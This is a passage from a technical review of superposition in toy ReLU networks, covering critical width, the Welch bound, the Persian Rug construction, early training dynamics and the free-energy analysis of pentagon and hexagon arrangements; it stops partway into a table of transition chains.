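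To explain the transition, Guo and colleagues replace the trained network with a simpler one. They assume that r features have vectors of equal length and equal biases, while the other n − r have zero vectors. The average loss per feature is then

L = (r/n)L_rep + (1 − r/n)L_drop

L_drop is the variance of a feature, as in the two-feature case. If active values have mean v̄ and variance σ², this variance is close to p(v̄² + σ²) for small p.

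L_rep depends on the interference. Each represented feature receives a small contribution from every other active, represented feature, some positive and some negative. With many contributions, their sum is approximately Gaussian. Its variance, for vectors of length 1, is the product of three factors: the number of active represented features, the mean square of an active value, and the average squared overlap between two vectors. For the overlap they insert the smallest value that r vectors in m dimensions can have, a limit known as the Welch bound:

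(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

When r is much larger than m this is about 1/m, which is also what random directions give. Hence the name of the approximation.

Next they choose the length and the bias that minimise L_rep. The bias has a hard job. With 50 active features out of 10,000, there are 199 inactive features for every active one, and the bias must keep almost all of them silent. For very sparse features, the best bias lies about √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations of the interference below zero, or 3.3 standard deviations in this case. It also lowers the outputs of active features. Longer vectors can make up for this on average but not for every value at once, so the remaining error depends on how much the active values vary:

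L_rep ≈ 2σ² · Ē²r/(n²m) · ln(n/Ē)

The last step is to choose r. Putting the pieces together gives

L ≈ 2σ² · Ē²r²/(n³m) · ln(n/Ē) + (1 − r/n) · (Ē/n)(v̄² + σ²)

The first term grows with the square of r, because an additional feature brings its own error and also adds interference to all the others. The second term falls in a straight line. Their sum has a single minimum at r/n = m/m*, where

m* = 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²) · Ē ln(n/Ē)

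Once m reaches m*, r equals n and can't grow further. For active values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the factor in front is exactly 1, and m* is about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000. Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks with these settings as fully represented at widths of 350 and above.

The loss behaves differently on the two sides. Far below m*, most of it comes from dropped features, so it is about (Ē/n)(v̄² + σ²) and hardly depends on the width. Far above m*, it is

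L ≈ 2σ²Ē²/(mn) · ln(n/Ē)

Doubling the width then halves the loss, a pattern that related work also reports in language models. Doubling the number of active features multiplies the loss by almost four. The trained networks followed both trends.

Some of the finer predictions fail. The formula for r predicts that the number of represented features per dimension is constant below m*, but in trained networks it peaks near the transition. The formula for m* also implies that more variable active values raise the critical width, but they lower it. Solving the approximation numerically, without the simplifications for very sparse features, gives the correct direction for this effect. The growth of m* with Ē ln(n/Ē) is therefore better supported than the factor in front of it.

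The Gaussian assumption slightly overestimates the loss. When Guo and colleagues forced all vectors to have the same length and trained only that length, the directions and the biases, the average squared overlap fell to the Welch bound, as assumed. But in wider networks the interference became skewed, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian has. Those are the values that get past the bias, so the trained networks had a somewhat lower loss than predicted.

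### The link to compressed sensing

The expression Ē ln(n/Ē) was already known from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. A signal with n entries, only k of them nonzero, can typically be reconstructed from about k log(n/k) random linear measurements. Here the m hidden activations correspond to the measurements.

Compressed sensing results, though, are about when recovery is possible, while the toy model's critical width is the point where storing every feature becomes worthwhile. The usual compressed sensing methods search for the sparsest signal that fits the measurements, which can recover the original exactly. The toy model has one linear map and one ReLU, and it always leaves some error when features overlap. In the derivation above, the logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be larger when there are more inactive features to silence.

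### Unequal frequencies and bursts of activity

Guo and colleagues then gave the features different frequencies, making the probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε). Networks too narrow for all the features mostly kept the common ones. As ε increased, the loss fell but the critical width rose, because the rarest features contribute little to the loss and are the last to be represented.

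The simplest form of the approximation can't explain the lower loss, because for very sparse features it depends only on the average frequency. It treats all represented features alike, whereas common features had more room in the trained networks. Guo and colleagues measured this with a leverage score, another way of dividing the m dimensions among the features. More common features had higher scores and received less interference, so their biases were less negative and their vectors shorter. A calculation that assumes small differences in frequency predicts the direction of each effect but overstates its size. This is unsurprising at ε = 0.2, where the most common feature is already about five times as frequent as the average.

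The features divide into two groups only up to about ε = 1. At ε = 2, the lengths vary continuously from common to rare features, so no clear line separates represented features from dropped ones.

They also tested a limited form of correlation, in which the number of active features varies more from input to input than it would if the features were independent. No particular features tend to be active together, so this can't produce the perpendicular bundles described earlier. More variation raised the critical width. It also raised the loss above that width but made little difference below it, because dropped features cause the same error whether or not they are active together.

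### The Persian Rug

In *The Persian Rug*, an earlier analysis of large networks, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) reached much the same loss by a different method. They trained a version of the model with separate weights for compression and reconstruction, and examined the n × n product of the two weight matrices, which plays the role of WᵀW. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were all about 1.29 and the biases about −0.18, each with a spread of 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise.

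As n grew to 8,192, these differences between features shrank further, and the interference came closer to a Gaussian. The loss then depends only on the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the variance of the interference. Training can set the first two freely, but Cowsik and colleagues prove that the variance, relative to the diagonal, is at least the variance of one feature times (n/m − 1). This lower limit is essentially the Welch bound again.

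They then built a network by hand that reaches this limit. It starts from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. Picking m of its n rows and dividing by √m gives n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions. A plot of their overlaps shows a fractal pattern like a Persian rug, unlike the noise in a trained network. Yet once they had tuned the scale and the bias, its loss matched that of the trained networks almost exactly. In this regime, it therefore doesn't matter which features overlap with which, provided that the overlaps are small, evenly spread and no larger in total than necessary.

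For sparse features, Cowsik and colleagues find a loss proportional to p when m/n is far below p, and to p²n/m, up to logarithms, when m/n is far above p. Since Ē = np, this matches the scaling Guo and colleagues found on either side of m*. Cowsik and colleagues also show that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each output separately could reduce the loss by at most a constant factor, up to logarithms, because interference has destroyed information about the exact values.

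The two papers differ on narrow networks. Cowsik and colleagues report that identical features become more alike as n grows at every width and sparsity they mapped, while Guo and colleagues find that they split into two groups below m*. The separate reconstruction weights might partly explain the difference. The loss does little to distinguish the two arrangements, because in a very narrow network both have a loss close to that of representing nothing.

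### From polytopes to noise

Antipodal pairs, one of the small shapes, reach the Welch bound just as the noise-like overlaps do. When n = 2m, each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with every other feature, so its squared overlaps add up to 1, which equals the bound of n/m − 1. A Persian rug of the same size has the same total, but spreads it across many features instead of concentrating it in one partner.

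Cowsik and colleagues measured this concentration with the ratio

Σ|W_ij|³ / (Σ W_ij²)^(3/2)

where W_ij is an off-diagonal entry of the product matrix and the sums run over j. It is 1 if a feature overlaps with a single other feature and close to 0 if many small overlaps contribute. The ratio fell towards 0 in large networks at every sparsity. In smaller networks, it was low only when features were relatively dense. Small networks with sparse features are where a few large overlaps dominate, as they do in polytopes.

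Crowding is a likely reason for the change. When 10,000 features share 350 dimensions, each gets 0.035 of a dimension, less than a tenth of what it would get in a square antiprism. Packing features that tightly into two or three dimensions would make many of them point in nearly the same direction. Spreading each feature's overlap across thousands of others keeps each individual overlap small.

### Why the change is sharp in some experiments and gradual in others

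The experiments vary different things and measure different things:

| Experiment | What varies | What is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2 features in 1 dimension or 5 in 2 | Importance or sparsity | Vectors of single features, lowest loss | Jump |
| Elhage and colleagues, 400 features in 30 dimensions | Sparsity of all features | Average dimensions per feature | Plateaus at 1 and 1/2 |
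| *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, quadratic model | Importance of one feature, sparsity of all | That feature's share | Jump if dense, gradual if sparse |
| Guo and colleagues, 10,000 features | Width | Fraction of features represented | Gradual rise to 1 |

The change looks gradual partly because it is averaged over many features. Below the critical width, almost every feature in the networks of Guo and colleagues is still either represented or left out, and only the number represented changes gradually. By the formula for r, one more dimension makes room for about 38 more features, or 0.4% of the total, whereas in a network with two features, a single feature is half of the total.

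Averaging alone doesn't rule out a jump, since large systems can also change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. The fraction of represented features could have jumped from 60% to 100% at some width. Whether it jumps depends on the shape of the loss. In the five-feature experiment, the loss curves of two separate solutions cross, so the best solution changes abruptly. In the random-projection approximation, the loss has one minimum as a function of r, and widening the network moves that minimum gradually towards n. The slope of r/n against m changes at m*, but r/n itself does not jump. This kink is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many features, because the width of a real network changes in whole steps.

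In the quadratic model, even a single feature's share changes smoothly when features are sparse. This is possible because the model has one large block.

Size also affects how far one can trust a single training run. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the loss and the fraction of represented features varied too little to see in their plots. But with two hidden dimensions, separate runs on the same data can end with the features arranged in different shapes.

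## In what order do features appear during a training run?

A run starts from small random weights, so every feature already has a tiny vector that overlaps the others at random. If the features are identical, nothing favors a particular order. A calculation suggests that their vectors first grow together, as they would in a linear network, and that the ReLU then separates the features into stored and dropped ones. If the features differ, the important and common ones grow first.

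### The linear stage

The calculation needs three assumptions. The features are independent, identically distributed and equally important, each with variance σ² = p/3 − p²/4. Training is plain gradient descent with very small steps, so the weights follow a smooth path in time t, where one unit of t is 1/η steps at learning rate η. Every ReLU is open, meaning it receives a positive number and passes it on unchanged.

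The last assumption is reasonable near the start. While the weights are tiny, the best output for each feature is its average, p/2, so training pushes the biases towards p/2. At p = 0.1 the biases approach this value about 16 times as fast as the weights grow. A bias of p/2 then outweighs the tiny overlaps, and the model is linear. If each bias stays at its best value, the average loss is

L = σ²||I − WᵀW||²

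where the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. Moving W against the gradient of this loss gives

dW/dt = 4σ²W(I − WᵀW)

The matrix W picks out m perpendicular directions in the n-dimensional input space and stretches each by a factor s, called a singular value. Under this equation the directions stay fixed and only the factors change, each independently of the others:

ds/dt = 4σ²s(1 − s²)

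If s starts at s₀, the solution is

s² = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀² − 1)e^(−8σ²t))

This is an S-shaped curve. With p = 0.1 and s₀ = 0.01, s² reaches one half at t = 37, but is only 0.01 at half that time. Starting from smaller weights increases the time to reach one half only logarithmically.

When every s has reached 1, WᵀW is a projection onto the m-dimensional subspace determined by the initial W. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians, every orientation of this subspace is equally likely, so the linear stage doesn't favour any feature. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the squared lengths ||W_i||² average 30/400, or 0.075, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. For a projection, the dimensionality D_i equals ||W_i||², so every feature has a small share of a dimension and none has a clear direction of its own.

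The 30 singular values rise almost together. In a random matrix of this shape, the largest is typically less than twice the smallest, so their rises are separated by only about a quarter of the time each one takes. The loss therefore falls by 7.5% in a single S-curve. Thirty antipodal pairs would lower it by about 14% at p = 0.1, so roughly half of the possible improvement must come after the linear stage.

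Saxe and colleagues derived the same kind of curve for linear networks with separate weights for compression and reconstruction. Their exact solution requires starting weights that keep different directions from interacting, but simulations from small random weights followed it closely. A nonlinear network with tanh activations also followed it closely on the same task, although they caution that this match probably depends on the problem.

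In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for a different kind of nonlinear network. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent initially makes almost the same predictions as a simple linear model. If the inputs vary by comparable amounts in all directions, this agreement lasts until the linear model is nearly as good as it can get. The theorem does not apply directly to the toy model, because the proof requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input and the toy model's is narrower. The toy model is also linear early on for a different reason, which is that its biases keep the ReLUs active.

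### Why the rise is sudden

The S-shape arises because the network uses each direction twice, once to compress the input and once to reconstruct it. A compressed signal is useless if the network can't read it out, and a readout is useless if there is no signal. Saxe and colleagues' equations show this directly. If a and b are the strengths of the two layers for one direction, and s is now the strength they need to reach together, then up to a constant

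da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

The gradient on each layer's strength, a or b, is proportional to the strength of the other layer. Both strengths start small, so they grow slowly at first, but each increase in one speeds up the growth of the other until the product ab approaches its target.

A single weight has no such delay. With the loss ½(1 − a)², the gradient is largest at the start, and the error shrinks exponentially from the first step. Requiring more parts lengthens the delay. Suppose that k equal weights must multiply to 1, with the loss ½(1 − a₁a₂…a_k)², and that each starts at 0.01. The time until their product reaches one half is

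| Number of weights k | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | about 100 |
| 4 | about 5,000 |

With two weights, growth is exponential, so the time before a component appears depends on the logarithm of the weights' starting size, a. With three or more, the gradient on each weight is a product of several small numbers, and the time grows as a power of 1/a. Components that are only useful together can therefore appear abruptly, even though gradient descent has been improving all of them from the start.

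### How the ReLU ends the linear stage

The linear calculation fails once some ReLUs receive negative inputs. Suppose only feature j is active, at full strength. The ReLU for feature i then receives b_i + W_i·W_j. With b_i near p/2, this sum is negative when the overlap W_i·W_j falls below about −p/2. The output is then zero, which is correct, so this input no longer pushes the two vectors back towards a right angle.

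Two features in one dimension show what follows. Let the two weights start with equal size and opposite sign, so that W = [0.71s, −0.71s]. The overlap is −s²/2, and the first ReLU closes when s² reaches p. Starting from s = 0.01, the linear solution gives these times:

| p | s² when a ReLU first closes | Time of closing | Time when linear s² would reach 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 174 | 348 |
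| 0.1 | 0.1 | 28 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | never exceeds 1 | – | 14 |

With sparser data, the linear stage ends while the vectors are still shorter, but it lasts for more training steps because rare features produce smaller gradients, which slow training.

In the linear network, the two vectors stop growing at length 0.71, where the interference between them balances the benefit of lengthening them. In the ReLU network, the vectors keep growing towards length 1 once the ReLUs remove the interference on inputs with one active feature, and the bias falls towards zero. The loss at p = 0.1 can then fall to about 0.003, the value for an antipodal pair, compared with 0.031 for the linear network. If the two weights start equal with the same sign, no ReLU closes during the linear stage, and the run follows the linear network's curve to the end.

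In larger networks, interference from several active features can close a ReLU even when no single overlap is large enough. With 400 features in 30 dimensions and p = 0.5, the bias is 0.25 and the typical total interference that the linear stage would eventually produce is about 0.09, so almost all ReLUs stay open. At p = 0.1 both are about 0.05. At p = 0.01 the interference is three times the bias, and many ReLUs close well before the linear stage would have finished.

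The ReLU also gives individual features a special role for the first time. Rotating the feature axes does not change the linear loss, so any mixture of features is as good as a single one. The ReLU acts on each feature's output separately, so the same rotation changes the result. The model can then lower the loss by storing some features and dropping others.

Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition forms early in training or only once a network runs short of dimensions. For identical sparse features, the calculation predicts that the network uses overlapping directions from early on, without first storing m features on perpendicular axes.

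### When features differ

When sparse features differ in importance, the order in which they appear depends on importance times frequency. While the weights are tiny, the vector of feature i grows at the rate 4I_iσ_i², where I_i is the feature's importance and σ_i² is its variance, roughly p_i/3 for a sparse feature with frequency p_i. Saxe and colleagues found the corresponding rule in their linear networks, where the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its strength. In one of the basic toy experiments, each feature's importance is 0.7 times that of the one before. At that ratio, before the features start to compete, the fifth feature's vector takes about four times as long as the first's to reach a given size.

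Whether a late feature is learned at all then depends on competition with features already learned. Take two features in one dimension with importances 1 and I, where the first has reached full length and the second's weight w₂ is still tiny. In the linear model, w₂ shrinks because its interference with the more important feature raises the loss by more than representing the second feature lowers it. With a ReLU, a negative w₂ avoids this interference, because the first feature's bias is now near zero and even a slight negative overlap makes its ReLU output zero. For sparse features, a negative w₂ then grows in magnitude at a rate of about 2Iσ², half its original rate, whereas a positive one shrinks at a rate of 2(1 − I)σ².

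When features differ in importance, superposition can form later in training. In a network with only one dimension, an important feature first occupies it alone, and a less important feature then joins it in the opposite direction. In a network with more dimensions, the later feature can grow in more directions, so what happens to it depends less on a single sign.

### Jumps in feature dimensionality

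Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's dimensionality, D_i, over the training of a model with many equally important, equally sparse features. They chose a model in which all the represented features ended in antipodal pairs. During training, some features jumped between dimensionality values and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They called these "energy level" jumps, by analogy with the separate levels an electron can occupy in an atom.

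A limited supply of dimensions would explain why some features lose dimensionality when others gain it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) examined 3,200 trained toy models, each with 1,024 features, covering 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity. In nearly all of them, the features' dimensionalities added up to approximately the width, m. This result covers only finished networks, but the total is also close to m at the start of training. For 400 random vectors in 30 dimensions it is about 28, and at the end of the linear stage it is exactly 30. If the total stays near 30 in between, a feature can gain dimensionality only if others lose it.

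The features are identical, so exchanging a stored feature for a dropped one leaves the loss unchanged. For the loss to drop, the network must also have changed the shape of the arrangement. For example, a feature with a dimension to itself might begin sharing it with a dropped feature, so that the first feature's D_i falls from 1 to 1/2 while the second's rises from 0 to 1/2. Their total stays at 1, but at p = 0.1 the loss on the two features falls by about nine-tenths. Elhage and colleagues did not break down the jumps in this way, so this is only one possible mechanism.

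*Toy Models of Superposition* describes jumps in feature dimensionality as dominating the learning dynamics of toy models with many features, but it shows them in detail for only one run, selected for its simple final state. The plot of that run shows that such jumps can occur and coincide with drops in the loss, but not how often they occur or what share of the total improvement they account for.

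### Six features on the way to an octahedron

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three hidden dimensions, so its feature vectors could be plotted as moving points in space. The six features came in two sets of three, and the features in each set were always active together. Training passed through distinct stages, visible in the loss curve, and in each stage the arrangement of the points changed in a different, simple geometric way.

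They interpret the early part as the linear solution that principal component analysis would give. The three features in a set vary mostly together. The variance is 5p/6 − 3p²/4 along the direction in which all three rise together, but only p/12 along the directions that describe differences between them. In the linear calculation, the shared direction therefore grows about ten times as fast when features are sparse. The three vectors of each set should first form a single bundle, so the network should represent which set is active before it represents the differences between features in that set.

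The bundles must later spread out, because in the final octahedron the three features of one set point along the positive axes and the three of the other set point along the negative axes. Features in the same set are perpendicular, and each points in the opposite direction from one feature in the other set, as in the other networks with correlated features.

An octahedron is also two parallel triangles, one rotated by 60° from the other, with one correlated set at the corners of each. Stretching or squashing it along the line between the triangles gives a triangular antiprism. This helps explain the other routes that Elhage and colleagues observed. In some runs the vectors went straight towards an antiprism, while in others they formed antipodal pairs. The octahedron seemed to be a strong attractor, meaning that runs tended to end there. Elhage and colleagues presumed that the route depends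 on which shape the vectors are closest to when the earlier stage ends.

They also compared the octahedron run with earlier work on hierarchical data, in which vectors for broad categories split into vectors for narrower ones. That work tracked which vectors branch from which, whereas the octahedron run also shows where the vectors move. The two-set experiment is small and its data unusually orderly, so it shows that formation can proceed by simple geometric steps, but not that these steps are typical.

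### Are smooth loss curves made of many small jumps?

Large models usually have smooth loss curves. After seeing jumps in their toy model, Elhage and colleagues suspected that these curves are "in fact composed of many small jumps of features between different configurations". As support, they cited sudden changes that others had found in language models and in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, but they did not test the idea on a larger model themselves.

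If a thousand features each abruptly lower the loss by a thousandth of the total reduction, at different times, the overall loss curve looks smooth. Theoretical models make this precise. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies a set of tasks that each require working out whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Under some conditions, the model finishes learning one task before it starts the next. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) finds that when a network must learn separate components, abrupt learning curves with different timing can add up to a smooth power law, but only if there are many components.

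But a smooth overall loss is equally consistent with parts that improve smoothly, so the parts have to be measured separately. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) measured some of them in a version of the language model BERT trained with a particular attention pattern suppressed. After a certain point, the model's overall validation loss fell gradually, but its ability to use phrases of different lengths improved in successive bursts, beginning with the longest phrases. The paper describes this result as suggestive. It comes from one unusual training setup, and phrase lengths are not individual features.

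Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such events without choosing the skills in advance. Their method splits the change in loss on each prediction into parts caused by the weights moving along different directions. It then groups predictions whose partial losses change in similar ways at similar times.

They tested the method on a three-layer language model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping predictions by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a 1. At most 51% of the predictions in any of those groups involved a carry, while one of the new method's groups reached 97%. About 36% of the new method's groups had what the paper calls a hidden breakthrough, a change that began after the average loss had levelled off. None of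 the groups from ordinary loss curves had one. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method also found groups of predictions that shared a recognisable grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The paper dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's slope changes most in one direction. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the count measures how late a change comes, and only the plots can show whether it is abrupt. The method also discards predictions whose loss increases along the chosen direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction in weight space might combine several concepts in superposition.

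The largest test measured learning on individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model predicts. For *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. In the main run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token of a fixed validation set, always in the same context. They fitted a separate S-curve to each token's loss, so the starting level, final level, timing and steepness could differ between tokens.

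The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell over a limited period and levelled off again. The timing was similar in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that it depends mostly on the token and its context. The loss fell early in training for many tokens and later for progressively fewer. Wang and colleagues combined this distribution of times with a single average shape for the drop and closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. When they gave more weight to training samples whose tokens were about to be learned, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

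This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide localised improvements in a model of realistic size, but weaker evidence that those improvements are sudden. An S-curve with adjustable steepness can fit a slow change as well as a fast one, and Wang and colleagues say they use it as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data, without claiming that learning follows that exact form. A drop in a token's loss also does not reveal any particular change in the geometry, because predicting one token may depend on several features, and one feature may help predict thousands of tokens.

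*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which larger models seem to improve suddenly if you compare only their final versions. Within individual training runs, accuracy on these tasks fluctuated but mostly rose smoothly. This suggests that some apparent breakthroughs happen gradually during training. But task accuracy is an average over many examples, so it could hide smaller jumps just as the overall loss does.

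None of these tests tracks feature directions through a smooth stretch of training, which is what the 2022 conjecture is about. A result from a simplified model also gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, a network without overlap learned its features one after another, whereas a network with overlap learned all 1,024 in parallel. If large models behave like the second network, their loss curves could be smooth because many features improve gradually at the same time.

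## Why does training stall and then jump?

Training slows wherever the gradient is small, including near every critical point. If the weights pass close to one and then move to lower loss, the loss curve shows a plateau followed by a drop. In the fullest worked example, which has six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues observed plateaus at the losses of critical points shaped like regular polygons and their variants.

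### How a saddle holds up a run

The linear network shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Let two features with variance 1 and importances 1 and I share one dimension, with I below 1. The weights [0, 1], which store only the less important feature, are a critical point. If w₁ moves slightly away from zero, the loss becomes

L ≈ 1 − (1 − I)w₁²

The loss therefore falls as w₁ moves either way, although it rises if w₂ changes, so the point is a saddle. Gradient descent gives

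dw₁/dt = 2(1 − I)w₁

The push on w₁ is proportional to w₁ itself, so w₁ grows exponentially from its small starting value. If growth stayed exponential, w₁ would go from 0.01 to 1 in a time of ln(100)/(2(1 − I)), which is 4.6 for I = 0.5, 23 for I = 0.9 and 230 for I = 0.99. The loss hardly changes for most of that time, because the improvement depends on the square of w₁.

The length of a plateau depends mainly on how gently the loss falls away from the saddle. The starting distance from the saddle matters less because it affects the length only through its logarithm, as in the linear stage. The S-curves in that stage start slowly because the all-zero weights are also a saddle.

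A ReLU network can stall in other ways. It may sit in a shallow minimum until random variation between training batches moves it out. Or one of its ReLUs may be dead, meaning that it receives only negative inputs, so it outputs zero on every example and passes no gradient back. The loss is then exactly flat with respect to that ReLU's bias. All of these stalls produce a flat loss curve, so telling them apart requires looking at the weights.

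### Why regular polygons are critical points

In Chen and colleagues' version of the model, every input has exactly one active feature, so the network can make only two kinds of error. It can reconstruct the active feature badly, or it can produce false outputs on the inactive ones.

A k-gon is an arrangement in which k feature vectors have the same length ℓ and the same bias b and point to the corners of a regular polygon. The remaining features have zero vectors. Rotating the polygon by one corner or reflecting it, then relabelling the features, changes neither the arrangement nor the loss. The gradient must share these symmetries, so it has no sideways component for any vector and can only change the k lengths together and the k biases together. To find a critical point, it is therefore enough to choose ℓ and b so that the derivatives of the loss with respect to both are zero.

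For k = 5, 6 or 7, only a feature's two nearest neighbours lie at an acute angle to it. With c = cos(360°/k), the error when a stored feature is active is, in units where a feature with constant zero output costs 1,

E = 2(cℓ² + b)³/(cℓ²) + (1 − ℓ²)² − 3(1 − ℓ²)b + 3b² + b³/ℓ⁴ + b³/ℓ²

The first term is the false output on the two neighbours, and the rest is the error on the active feature. If the other n − k features always output zero, the loss of the whole network is

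L = (kE + n − k)/(3n)

Setting the derivatives of E with respect to ℓ and b to zero gives ℓ = 1.17 and b = −0.28 for the pentagon, and ℓ = 1.32 and b = −0.62 for the hexagon. Neighbouring features are closer together in the hexagon, so it needs a more negative bias to suppress the interference, and it outputs zero for activations below 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the pentagon. Each stored feature adds 0.145 to the loss in the hexagon and 0.047 in the pentagon. But with six features the pentagon has to drop one, which accounts for 81% of its loss, and the hexagon's total loss is lower.

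Each added corner increases the loss by more than the one before. The total loss from the stored features is 0.24 for five, 0.87 for six, 1.75 for seven and 2.77 for eight. The eighth feature adds 1.02, slightly more than the loss from leaving it out, so with eight features a heptagon has a lower loss than an octagon. Chen and colleagues found no such solution for larger polygons, up to 203 corners, unless the number of corners is a multiple of four.

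The square has ℓ = 1 and b = 0. It reconstructs its four features perfectly because neighbouring features are at right angles and opposite ones interfere only negatively, so all of its loss comes from the features it drops.

Several variants of these polygons are also critical points. A dropped feature can have any negative bias, in which case it outputs zero, or a bias of exactly 1/(2n), the feature's average value. For six features, this bias is 1/12 and lowers the loss due to dropping the feature from 1 to 0.875. A corner of the square can also be dead, with a bias so negative that its ReLU always outputs zero. Chen and colleagues write a plus for each dropped feature with a positive bias and a minus for each dead corner, so 4⁺⁺⁻ is a square with two such features and one dead corner. They list 18 families of critical points for six features but don't claim that the list is complete.

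### Counting the directions that matter

The local learning coefficient λ describes how large a region around a critical point has nearly the same loss. The volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of the critical point by less than a small ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions and is flat in all the others, the region's width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

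A network with six features and two hidden dimensions has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). In the hexagon, rotating all the vectors together is the only direction that leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 directions raise it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

The pentagon has three more flat directions. As long as the dropped feature keeps a negative bias and a short enough vector, its bias and the two components of its vector can change without affecting any output. That leaves 14 directions that are not flat, so λ = 7. Storing the sixth feature fixes these three numbers, and each adds 1/2 to λ, for a total rise of 3/2.

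| Arrangement | Features stored | λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5) | 5 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias at 1/12 (5⁺) | 5 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon (6) | 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The 5⁺ arrangement stores one fewer feature than the hexagon but has the same coefficient. Its sixth bias is positive, which makes the sixth ReLU active, so any change to that bias or to the sixth vector changes the output and raises the loss.

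This counting fails for squares. Turning two neighbouring vectors towards each other creates interference, but turning them apart does not, so the loss curves differently in the two directions. For squares among six features, Chen and colleagues could only estimate λ numerically.

### How the posterior weighs loss against complexity

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory connects λ to the number of training examples T. The posterior probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−T·L), where L is the loss on the training examples. A region of weights has a large share of the posterior if it contains weights with low loss, or very many weights with tolerable loss.

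The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability, up to a constant that all regions share. For a region around a critical point,

F ≈ T·L + λ log T + c

The first term is the penalty for loss. The second term comes from volume, because only weights whose loss is within about 1/T of the minimum still contribute much, and their volume is proportional to T^(−λ). The constant c includes everything that does not grow appreciably with T. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

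The penalty for each extra unit of loss grows in proportion to T, while the penalty for each extra unit of complexity grows only in proportion to log T. With few examples, a simple arrangement can therefore have the lower total penalty despite its higher loss, but with enough examples, the arrangement with the lower loss always does.

To predict when the hexagon overtakes the pentagon, one also needs the constants. Chen and colleagues assume that the prior contributes most of the difference. Their prior is a standard normal distribution for every weight and bias, which adds half the sum of the squared weights and biases to F. This comes to 3.62417 for the pentagon and 6.37767 for the hexagon, whose vectors are longer and whose biases are larger. (The pentagon's figure is a lower bound, because the dropped feature's bias can take any negative value.) The two free energies are equal when

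−0.02055T + 1.5 log T + 2.7535 = 0

The solution is T = 601. Without the constants it would be about 445, so they matter a good deal at this scale. The same formula gives the odds on either side:

| T | Hexagon : pentagon |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 : 170 |
| 500 | 1 : 6 |
| 601 | 1 : 1 |
| 700 | 6 : 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 : 1 |

The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of many examples, so experiments must test whether it works at 600. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability. They ran six chains on each of ten datasets for every value of T, keeping 3,000 samples per dataset. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the vectors and the number of positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples.

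They also checked whether the individual samples sorted as pentagons and hexagons were close to those shapes. They were close when there were more than 400 examples. With fewer, many samples lay far from any known critical point, and the sorting became unreliable. At 4,000 examples the sampling broke down, because most chains could no longer leave the region where they had started.

Smaller versions of the model also behaved as predicted. With five features, the posterior moved from squares to pentagons as T grew. The 4⁺ arrangement never dominated, although its loss is lower than the plain square's. With four features, the square has zero loss and dominated at every T.

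The estimate of 601 leaves out a factor of ½ that Chen and colleagues include in front of the squared error in their probability model. Including it would halve the loss term and move the predicted switch to about 1,300 examples. The sampling code may have left out the factor too, which would make the comparison fair. If it didn't, the close match is partly luck. The order of the arrangements doesn't depend on this factor.

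### What the training runs did

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. In the first experiment, each run started at some version of the square, with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added, and passed through the data 4,500 times. They chose this start to make transitions easier to see, but only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced one.

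In the second experiment, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at T = 100. The posterior is spread widely with so few examples, so these runs began from much more varied weights. They also plateaued at the losses of the catalogued critical points.

Across both experiments, the transitions formed four chains. The losses below follow from the costs given earlier, 0 for a stored corner of the square, 1 for a feature that outputs zero and 0.875 for one that outputs its average, all divided by 18:

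| Chain | Features stored | Loss |
|---|---|---|
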